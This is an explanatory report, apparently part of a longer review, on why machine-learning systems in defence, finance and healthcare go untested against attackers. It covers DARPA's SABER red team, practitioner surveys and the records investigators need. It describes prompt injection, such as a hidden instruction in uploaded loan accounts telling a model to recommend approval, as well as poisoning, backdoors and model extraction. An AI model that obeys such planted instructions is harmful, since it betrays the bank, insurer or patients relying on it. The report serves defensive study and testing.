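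SABER's red team will attack a ground vehicle that carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone that carries colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team has to consider effects on several sensors. This makes the test more realistic, because a pattern printed to fool a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one. The team can also combine physical tricks with hacking.

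How much the testers are told about the target will vary. This matters because an enemy who captures a drone may be able to extract its model and develop an attack in private. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month phase with four exercises. DARPA's public descriptions set out these plans but give no attack success rates.

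### What an authorisation requires

An authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts a system's risk, follows much the same routine for an ML system as for any other. For a model that finds vehicles in drone footage and runs on a server at a headquarters, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The system's owner defines what the authorisation covers, such as the server, accounts and network connections, and rates the harm if someone steals, alters or blocks the data.
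2. The security team selects controls from a standard catalogue, such as access limits, encryption and activity logs.
3. Engineers put the controls in place and document them.
4. Assessors check the settings, interview staff and scan the software for known vulnerabilities. They may also try to break in.
5. The team lists the remaining faults and sets a date for fixing each one. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses.
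6. Staff monitor the system and reassess it after major changes.

Test results from the development stage can also inform the decision, according to Department of War guidance. But the general routine does not by itself require anyone to:

- film vehicles covered in adversarial patterns and count how many the model misses
- find out who could have added or relabelled training images
- search the model for hidden triggers
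- work out what an enemy could do with the model from a captured drone
- plant instructions in documents that a language model will read

An official can ask for any of these tests, and the Air Force's account of NIPRGPT shows that testers sometimes attack the model as well as the network. Two systems with the same authorisation may therefore have had very different tests.

Officials who want such tests also need people and methods. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. But the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

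DOT&E's record gives a similar impression. In the 2025 fiscal year, its cyber assessment programme listed 17 assessments of special capabilities and projects. Only one was listed under AI and machine learning, though others may have included ML components. The programme also held three working groups on AI assessment methods and the tools that red teams need to attack AI. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems, and for more trained cyber red teams.

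Ordinary cyber weaknesses remain common too. DOT&E found that six of the 12 systems it assessed could survive attack, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. It did not select these systems for their use of ML, so the result is weak evidence about models, but it suggests that an enemy could often attack the surrounding software rather than the model.

### Faster approval and the power to waive rules

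The Pentagon's Software Fast Track initiative, which began in 2025, is meant to speed up authorisation, which can be slow. It relies more on evidence from suppliers, such as lists of software components and outside assessments. This evidence will reveal a weakness in what a model has learned only if the assessors attack the model.

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January went further by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said officials would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

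The board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law, but it can waive the department's own rules, which include many of the detailed rules on authorisation. That doesn't mean it has cancelled any security test. Some waivers might be harmless, such as those that remove duplicate paperwork. To judge the effect, an outsider would need to know which requirements the board has waived, for which systems, and what testing took place instead.

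The strategy also calls for suppliers to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. Frequent updates can fix known weaknesses, but if a new model arrives every month and a thorough adversarial test takes six weeks, the department will always have replaced the model before its test is finished. A faster, automated test could cover each release, with a longer test for major changes.

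In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress also gave the department 180 days to develop a security policy for its AI and ML systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. That deadline fell on 16 June 2026, and a report on threats and security measures was due by 31 August. The policy has to cover data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

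Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) requires a security framework for the AI that the Department of Defense buys. The department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It can therefore demand more of a targeting model than of a writing assistant, but officials could also cite cost as a reason to drop an expensive test.

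The same act also requires a faster review process for products that need an authorisation to operate, according to AFCEA. The two aims are compatible if officials have enough skilled testers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes AI security as one area where Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. A House draft for fiscal 2027 likewise combines a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities with a framework for rapid deployment, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

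DOT&E has lost staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut civilian posts and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some of this fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with others.

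The remaining staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use a faster route for developing weapons to avoid some realistic tests. Many staff also had to oversee more programmes, often outside their own field. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving sensors. GAO identified a risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not show that this had happened to an ML system.

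### The military case for speed

Delay can lead to deaths, because troops who wait a year for better software must use worse software in the meantime, and an enemy that adopts AI sooner may find targets and react faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Michael also believes the department has used too little AI in the past. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-107* called for rapid use of AI to outpace adversaries in cyberspace.

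The NGC2 prototype supports part of this argument. Chiulli could identify specific faults because there was a working system to examine, and the Army says it fixed most of them quickly. A long review of written plans might have found fewer faults.

Early use is less likely to reveal weaknesses that a foreign state is saving for a war. A fraudster has to use an attack to make money from it, but a state can keep its best attack secret until fighting starts. Years of peacetime use without trouble would then be weak evidence that a detector is safe.

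Chinese state hackers planted a backdoor called BRICKSTORM in widely used business infrastructure, where it went undetected for a long time, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). BRICKSTORM was conventional software, so it isn't evidence that the hackers could deceive a military model. But a state with lasting access to a supplier's network could try to copy a model or tamper with its training data.

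A successful attack on a model could also affect many weapons at once. Human lookouts differ in experience and attention, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. If a thousand drones use the same model, a pattern that hides a tank from one could hide it from all of them. Testing before deployment is therefore more valuable for a widely used detector than for an office assistant that has no connections to other tools and can be switched off for a day.

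Testing need not always slow a programme down. In a separate review of weapons testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, testing in repeated rounds and collecting feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For a drone's detector, this could mean giving each new version to a red team while the first troops try it in exercises, then waiting for the red team's results before installing it in weapons.

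## Have these weaknesses been exploited, and would anyone know?

Criminals have deceived ML systems for money, but the best-documented cases involve simple tricks against identity checks, not attacks on hospitals or armed forces. Public records do not reliably show how common such attacks are, because an organisation can easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error and often has no duty to report one it notices.

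### What the public record contains

The best-documented attack by criminals took place in China. According to MITRE ATLAS, two people began bypassing the face-recognition check in a local government tax system in 2018. They bought photographs of faces on a black market, animated them to make them blink, and fed the video to the system in place of the phone's camera feed. They sent false invoices through a shell company and collected about $77 million. Banks that let customers open accounts on their phones rely on a similar check.

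In another ATLAS case, a man in the US claimed unemployment benefits under stolen identities. He put photographs of himself in wigs on false driving licences and wore the same wigs for his selfies. Each time, the face-matching model was right that both photographs showed the same man, so testing the model alone would not have revealed this weakness.

No public case of this kind in healthcare or defence is as well documented. That may reflect secrecy and poor records as much as a lack of attacks.

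Researchers have shown more sophisticated attacks on live products. EchoLeak worked against an office assistant in everyday use, though no attacker is known to have exploited it. In healthcare, CT-GAN intercepted scans inside a working hospital but tested its altered scans on radiologists separately, so nobody has shown the whole attack in live care. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated attacks on military AI in operational settings.

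Other incidents are ordinary break-ins at organisations that run AI. The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited faults in data-processing software and did not need to deceive a model. In 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that criminals had spent months breaking into servers running Ray, a program that spreads ML jobs across many computers, partly to mine cryptocurrency. Ray ran jobs for anyone who could reach it over the network.

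ATLAS's case studies include the Ray break-ins and exercises in which researchers attacked a system, so the total is not a count of attacks on models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, depends largely on press reports, so it is likely to miss attacks that victims never noticed or kept quiet.

### A survey of 139 practitioners

A survey can pick up incidents that never reached the press. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with ML whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers then asked what had happened.

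| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably not specific to ML | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents (3.6%) clearly described an attack on ML, and some of these cases are doubtful. Three were evasion cases. Two of them were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances. Of the two poisoning reports, one was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which required no technical skill beyond their normal work.

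The true share could be higher than 3.6%, because some of the nine vague replies may describe attacks on ML and some respondents might not have recognised an attack. Only 29% said they knew about attacks on ML. Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it. Opinions about which attacks matter are therefore weaker evidence than descriptions of what happened.

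The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. About 18 respondents worked in healthcare and seven in finance or insurance. Organisations that had encountered more circumventions, or expected to become a target, had more safeguards, such as documentation and incident response plans. Organisations that had used ML for longer also had more safeguards, but larger organisations did not. The link with past circumventions may exist because organisations invest in defence after an attack, or because those with better safeguards are more likely to notice attacks.

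Grosse and colleagues collected these answers before language models came into widespread use, so the results can't show how often attackers use prompt injection or misuse AI agents. The closest newer figure comes from IBM, which found that 21% of breached organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application in 2026. IBM counts attacks on a model's behaviour together with ordinary break-ins, so the two percentages are not evidence of a trend.

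### The argument that real attackers guess

Many academic attacks on ML rely on a model's gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given defences against the academic attacks a low priority. If this is right, much of the research tests attacks that organisations are unlikely to face.

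Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that they could trace to gradient-based or other adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. In a 2023 presentation, the researchers reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When they examined a small number of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

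That sample would miss a very good attack because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. Such an attack would make the detector confident that a phishing page was genuine, so nobody would have sent the page to the experts. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

Their other examples concern the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last, so the winner may well have spent more time. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort in queries. Of 88 papers on attacks against ML at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

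Of the same 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, whereas UK financial firms most often used gradient boosting in 2024. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers also tend to study a model on its own, while in practice it is one component of a larger pipeline. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix ML with other methods. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the first ones are meant to stop high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries.

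Later papers sometimes repeat the claim about gradients without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of models that detect network intrusions, cites Apruzzese to say that no real intruder is known to have used gradients. It also argues that the most practical attack is to make simple changes blindly and hope that one works, because an outsider can't normally see such a model's gradients or query it, and many of the features it uses depend on each other.

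Gradient tests are still useful for finding weaknesses that an attacker could discover in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The paper's gradient attack has much the same structure, but it uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. A bank's testers have the model, so they can use its gradient to save time even if they expect criminals to guess.

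A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with cheap attacks on the whole system. For an identity check, these include wigs, prepared videos and borrowed documents. For a fraud model, someone who understands card fraud should try to get payments past both the rules and the model, and record the hours and money spent. Gradient attacks deserve more of the budget when the adversary is rich and patient, such as a foreign state that has captured a drone.

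### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a hospital has noticed no attacks on a model. If an attack has a 5% chance of being noticed, and each attack is independent of the others, the chance that twenty attacks all pass unnoticed is

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. If a reviewer initially thought that no attacks and twenty attacks were equally likely, a clean record would lower the probability of twenty attacks only from 50% to about 26%. If each attack had a 50% chance of being noticed, that probability would instead fall to about one in a million.

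For an attack to enter the public record, somebody has to notice the wrong output, recognise it as an attack and disclose it. If organisations notice the wrong output in 20% of attacks, recognise half of those as attacks and disclose half of the ones they recognise, the public learns of only 5% of attacks. These numbers are invented, because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Assuming that the attacks are detected independently also overstates the chance of detection, because twenty attacks that use the same method will probably all get past the same monitor. If there is a 5% chance that the monitor can detect the method, and it otherwise misses every attack, there is a 95% chance that all twenty pass unnoticed.

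### Telling an attack from an error

Models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Suppose the hospital's letter-sorting model wrongly marks 2% of 10,000 referral letters a month as non-urgent. That is about 200 errors, and chance alone will often move the monthly total up or down by 20 or more. Ten extra errors caused by an attacker would not stand out in the total, although each one could delay somebody's cancer treatment.

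Accidents can also look like attacks. One practitioner surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described a security model that got worse after a single family of malware came to dominate its training data. It looked "kind of like a poisoning attack", but the cause was a badly configured filter.

An investigator needs records of individual cases to tell the two apart. The following would help with the main attacks described earlier.

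| Attack | Records to keep | Signs of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The exact input, the score, and the account, device and address it came from | Many similar inputs from one source, with scores that move towards the threshold |
| Poisoning | Who supplied and labelled each training record, and earlier versions of the model | The earlier version gets the case right, and the records behind the change come from a few contributors |
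| Prompt injection | All the text the model read, including hidden text, and every request it made to a tool | An instruction inside a document, followed by an action the user did not ask for |
| Model extraction | Each account's queries over several months | Queries that cover the range of possible inputs but serve no obvious business purpose |

A log of final outputs would contain almost none of this. The VA's hospitals could not identify which medical records a chatbot had helped to write, so they would struggle to begin an investigation. But detailed logs put patients' privacy at risk, because the full text that a hospital's model reads contains private information, and a copy of it gives thieves another target. The hospital needs to restrict access to the logs and decide how long to keep them.

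### Which incidents organisations must report

Most reporting duties apply only when an incident involves lost data, disrupted services or physical harm. In the US, a rule adopted in 2021 gives banks 36 hours to tell their regulator about a computer security incident that seriously disrupts their operations. Hospitals must report breaches of patient data, within 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused. Defence contractors have had to report cyber incidents affecting sensitive military information within 72 hours.

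An attack on a model can avoid all these triggers. A fraudster who gets a stolen card past a bank's model steals no data and disrupts no service, so the bank will probably record an ordinary fraud loss. A manipulated summary that a doctor corrects in time injures nobody. Even an attack that meets a reporting threshold may appear under a general heading. According to the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, technology and cyber issues were the source of 98% of the operational incidents that firms reported to the regulator in the previous year. That category is too broad to show how many incidents involved an ML system.

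According to Legal 500, the FCA said in a speech on 19 October 2026 that it would also apply its current major-incident rules to serious AI failures and near-misses. The Paypers describes the same statement as a view that firms' reporting "must extend" to them, which makes it less clear whether firms already have a legal duty to report them. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said near-miss reporting for AI agents was becoming a national security priority as well as a regulatory one.

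The FCA could learn a great deal from near-misses. If an insurer's assistant tries to email other customers' records to a claimant and a permission check blocks it, no customer is harmed, but the attempt shows that the model followed injected instructions. Other insurers using the same product would want to know. Deciding what counts as a near-miss is difficult, because an assistant that reads public email may receive hundreds of crude injections a week. A workable rule might cover only cases in which the model followed the instruction and a later control blocked the action.

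### What AI changes by making flaws cheaper to find

AI models that are good at finding software flaws help both defenders and intruders. In December 2026, the UK government confirmed that an AI trial called Project Dromos had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary papers that give a total of 1,352 in 548 code repositories over two pilots.

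The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes an early phase, in which teams from nine organisations met weekly to scan the government's publicly available code with advanced AI models. In a month they produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which was substantial because people had to check what the models produced. Some findings were already known, and other controls limited the danger.

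One serious flaw was in an automated process that helped to build a government digital service. Anybody could post a specially worded comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run part of the comment as a command. An intruder could have used this to steal passwords and alter the service's code. The flaw did not involve ML, but a bank or hospital may use similar processes to build and update its models.

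The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. As with the hospital's clean record, this is reassuring only to the extent that the departments were likely to notice an intruder. Attackers could have scanned the same code at a similar price, since the government publishes it.

Finding flaws has also become faster than fixing them. According to Mondaq, which summarises two papers that the FCA and the Bank of England published on 2 September 2026, after expert review, financial firms often reject a substantial share of the flaws the models report. The real ones can still put considerable pressure on repair staff. Models can also combine several minor flaws into one serious route of attack, which a team would miss if it fixed only the highest-rated flaws. Some suppliers have fewer engineers than the banks they serve, so a bank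 may have to wait for a repair it can't make itself.

Attackers seem to be using such tools. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. There is less evidence about individual attacks. After an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "AI-enabled", but did not explain what it had involved. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this, according to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026).

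The argument of Apruzzese and colleagues depends on attackers choosing the easiest method that works, so it has to be reconsidered as the difficulty of each method changes. Conventional break-ins through model servers, experiment trackers and data pipelines are likely to increase first, because these tools have been shown to be good at finding flaws in ordinary code. Attacking models directly may also become easier. Google DeepMind's experiments with groups of AI agents that refine prompt injections, described earlier, suggest that agents can now do the long trial and error that used to require a person. An organisation that ruled out an attack in 2024 because it would take an expert several weeks should check whether that is still true.

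## Why do the people who build and run these systems not examine them?

Many developers of ML systems have never thought about attackers. Many of those who have think that an attack is unlikely or that somebody else is dealing with it. Five studies of practitioners support these explanations, but their samples are small, and they mostly describe practice before language models were widely used. Few participants worked in hospitals or armed forces.

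### Developers who never considered an attacker

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 people who work with ML. The questionnaire briefly explained four attacks, including evasion and poisoning. About 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. If the 83 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 16% and 34%. (*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes this study as interviews with 72 people, which does not match the original paper.)

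The respondent whose comment gave the paper its title had a reasonable excuse, because they mainly built systems for research. An experimental model that nobody relies on may not need a security review until somebody puts it into use.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited without any mention of security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on ML, and only one had put a defence in place. Several had assumed that security applied to the data and not to the trained model.

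Thinking that security is important does not seem to make people learn about it. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 65% of respondents rated the security of ML models as important or very important, but these ratings barely correlated with how much respondents knew about it (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Knowledge correlated more strongly with years of ML experience (0.36), while degree level made no clear difference.

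A direct instruction to developers may do more than general awareness of security. Boenisch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which computer science students writing software used significantly more security measures only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. Knowing about security did not guarantee a secure result. The experiment involved 20 students and no ML, but it suggests that a bank should write "test this model against an attacker" into a developer's task.

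### Unaware, unconvinced or mistaken

Some practitioners know about possible attacks but consider them unlikely. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One of them, who worked on medical applications, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

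That judgement may be correct. Bieringer and colleagues accept that harmful attacks on ML may be rare, and a small company with no money or sensitive data at stake may have better uses for its time. Security staff can also have more pressing problems. One analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on ML looked "futuristic". All 28 organisations in that study called AI security important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

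But some people dismiss the risk for a poor reason. One participant in the start-up study, whose company let users upload images, was not worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it. As the previous section showed, that is weak evidence if the company would rarely notice an attack.

Other participants were mistaken about how the attacks work. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that let outsiders query its models. This person had heard of evasion but thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. A participant in the start-up study thought that poisoning would require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker could have uploaded poisoned data as an ordinary user. Both imagined a conventional break-in and concluded that conventional defences would be enough.

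In the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 14% of businesses without specific security practices for AI, or without plans for them, had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it. Another 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. Together, these answers cover at most 28% of the group, so ignorance and considered judgement do not fully explain why businesses lack these practices or plans.

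IFF Research (2025), which the government commissioned, reports that the interviews took place in January and February 2024 and that 47% of businesses using AI had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks. If 14% of that group had not considered the matter or did not know enough, they made up about 7% of all businesses using AI. This is a rough estimate, because the survey's 14% also covers businesses that were still planning to use AI.

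A reviewer can find out which explanation applies by asking the developer to describe one attack and explain why it would fail. A developer who has weighed the risk might answer that a fraudster would need hundreds of real payments to find a gap, and that the bank blocks a card after three refusals, which the reviewer can check. An answer about passwords and encryption suggests that the developer is thinking of a different kind of attack.

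### When accuracy tests stand in for security tests

Developers test their models constantly, which makes a missing security test easy to overlook. Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model's vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored a live model for attacks. Even if the 21 were a random sample, the true share who run such tests before release could be anywhere from about 1% to 23%, which is still a minority.

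The others mostly measured accuracy. Some also tried unusual inputs by hand, such as negative numbers, very large numbers and complicated sentences. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Such a test can reveal a careless mistake, but the colleagues had little to gain from finding a subtle weakness, and they were not trying to get a particular wrong answer, such as approval for a loan that the bank should refuse.

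Developers also adopt measures that happen to make attacks harder. Nine of the 15 people in the start-up study believed that their existing techniques would protect them, and some had introduced those techniques for other reasons. For example, several companies had people check the model's output, but only some participants realised that this also hinders an attacker. If managers don't know that a check protects the system, they might remove it to save time.

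One participant's company added cases the model was unsure about back into the training data. Bieringer and colleagues count retraining among the techniques that can make an attack harder, but an attacker who can supply some of the uncertain cases can use the retraining to poison the model.

Many of the people who evaluate products built on language models are not ML specialists. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is an interview study of 19 practitioners who build products on existing models and evaluate them. They included designers, software engineers and marketing staff, but nobody whose listed role was in security. The researchers deliberately chose a varied sample, so the study does not show who evaluates most products, but it does suggest that a team can evaluate a chatbot at length without anyone whose job is to think about attackers.

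Hiring red-teamers may not fill the gap, because "red-teaming" also has the looser sense described earlier. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with people who red-team generative AI, and its questions are about harmful content the models produce. One participant, on an eight-person team at a technology company, tested for racial and religious bias.

### Missing tools and training

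The best-known figure comes from Siva Kumar and colleagues, who state in their introduction that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Their detailed findings give the figure as 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that gave no usable answer. The introduction's figure seems to count those three as lacking tools. The shares are almost the same (89% and 88%), but the second covers only the organisations that gave a usable answer.

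Some tools already existed, and the same paper names three free software libraries for testing models against attacks. When Boenisch and colleagues asked about eight libraries for ML security and privacy later that year, very few respondents had used any of them, and only one library was familiar to about half. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees knew of a ready-made defence. Developers may therefore say they lack tools because no suitable tool exists, because the tools are hard to use, or because nobody has told them about the tools, and only the first problem requires new research.

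Official guidance has improved since then. *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* reports that in 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre published a code of practice for AI security and supported work on an international standard. But developers still need to know how to apply such guidance, and Appel notes that using the MITRE and NIST frameworks takes a high level of training, which organisations often lack.

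Training in ML security was scarce in every group researchers studied. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 30% of respondents had learned about ML security or privacy at university, while most relied on practice and self-study. Several people told Mink and colleagues that their company's security course covered passwords and phishing. Three had come across attacks on ML in a university course, but none could describe a concrete defence.

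Kakkad and colleagues tried a practical exercise with 15 students, most of whom specialised in information security. The students had 15 minutes for each of two puzzles, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more students than before disagreed with the statement that ML and security are unrelated. The researchers measured opinions and had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the students would test a real model any better.

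### Each team leaves it to another

ML developers often assign security to someone else. People told Mink and colleagues that it was a job for the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the company's owner. In the start-up study, four of the 15 participants passed responsibility for attacks on ML to others, such as another team or a client.

There is less evidence that security teams pass the task back to the developers. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed both groups and found that many security analysts expected widely used ML software to be secure already, because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released it. But even if the software contains no faults, a bank can use it to train a model that is easy to fool.

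Boenisch and colleagues report more favourable results. Most of their respondents said that somebody was responsible for securing ML models, though some, at companies of various sizes, answered "nobody". Several added that their IT department took care of it. An IT department can be formally responsible for the models and still protect only the servers, so this result doesn't contradict the interviews.

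Suppose a bank buys a language model to read loan applications from small businesses and recommend whether to approve them. The bank's data team fine-tunes the supplier's model on 20,000 past applications, the IT department hosts it, and a risk committee approves its use. The supplier and these three groups all do their own work competently.

| Party | What it checks | Question it leaves open | Who it assumes has answered |
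|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Whether the original model resists common attacks | Does fine-tuning weaken that resistance? | The data team |
| Data team | Whether recommendations match those of experienced loan officers | Can text in an applicant's documents change the recommendation? | The supplier |
| IT department | Logins, software updates and network connections | Who could add or relabel a training record? | The data team |
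| Risk committee | Whether the other three have submitted satisfactory reports | Has anybody attacked the complete system? | The other three together |

An applicant then uploads a set of accounts containing a hidden instruction to recommend approval. The IT department's controls let the file in because it arrives through the normal upload page. No past application contained such an instruction, so the data team's accuracy figure does not measure how the model responds to one. The supplier tested the model before the bank changed it, so its tests did not cover the version in use. The committee has three satisfactory reports, but none of them covers this attack.

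Adding more parties can make a test less likely. Suppose a party that knows it is the only one responsible would arrange an attack test 40% of the time, but a party that assumes another has done so would arrange one only 5% of the time. If four parties make that assumption and decide independently, the chance that at least one arranges a test is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 19%.

That is less than half the chance with a single party. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why four partial reviews may be less useful than one review by someone with a clear duty to do it.

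The bank could therefore make one person responsible for finding out whether an applicant can change the system's recommendation. That person could ask the supplier for its test results, the data team for a copy of the tuned model and the IT department for a safe place to run it, then have a tester add hidden instructions to 50 applications that loan officers would refuse, submit them and count how many the system recommends for approval.

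Someone examining the system would also need to follow the data from one team to the next. Mink and colleagues found that some data scientists did not know how their training data had been collected, while a data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. A backdoor planted during collection takes effect only in the finished system, so neither the data scientists nor the engineer would see the whole attack.

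### Whether reviewers know what to ask

None of the five studies set out to interview auditors, so the evidence on auditors' skills is indirect. The Australian regulator APRA found skill shortages in audit and risk teams and warned firms against treating AI as just another technology. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had worked with security teams that inspected their ML systems, but those teams tested the infrastructure. The problem is more one of scope than effort, since the teams did inspect the systems and could honestly report doing so.

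Reviewers may also need a different background from developers. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on ML, but found no such link for those with a background in ML. If this is right, a bank would benefit from including a security specialist in a model review, even one who has never trained a model.

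The statistics are too weak to rely on. The researchers ran six tests on 12 people, and the p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for work experience in security. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists. With six tests, a common correction requires a p-value below about 0.008, which neither result meets. The p-value for work experience in ML was 0.056, barely different from the one for work experience in security. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers recruited some of them at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the data are older than the 2026 publication date suggests.

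An auditor can discover that a test was never done without being able to do it themselves. If the auditor of the loan system asks whether the model has been tested, the data team can truthfully say yes and show its accuracy report. The auditor would learn more by asking to see the altered applications that a tester submitted and the model's response to each. If there are no such applications, nobody has done this test.

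Judging the quality of a test takes more skill. An auditor might read that 20 attempts to manipulate the loan model all failed and take this as proof of safety, but such a short test can easily miss a weakness, as shown earlier for prompt injection. The auditor would also need to know whether the tester changed tactics after each failure. An auditor who lacks the skill to judge the test could ask a specialist to assess the report, much as a financial auditor might ask an expert to value an unusual asset.

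### How far the findings apply

The way the researchers found their participants probably affected the results. The last column of the table is an inference.

| Study | Who took part | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations with fairly mature ML, many in security-sensitive fields, and no start-ups | Makes neglect look rarer |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security and privacy | Makes ignorance look rarer |
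| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at companies with fewer than 200 employees | May make neglect look more common than at large firms |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people recruited on a freelancing website | May miss tests by teams the participants never met |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 volunteers from a cybersecurity conference and a university's alumni network | Makes concern look more common |

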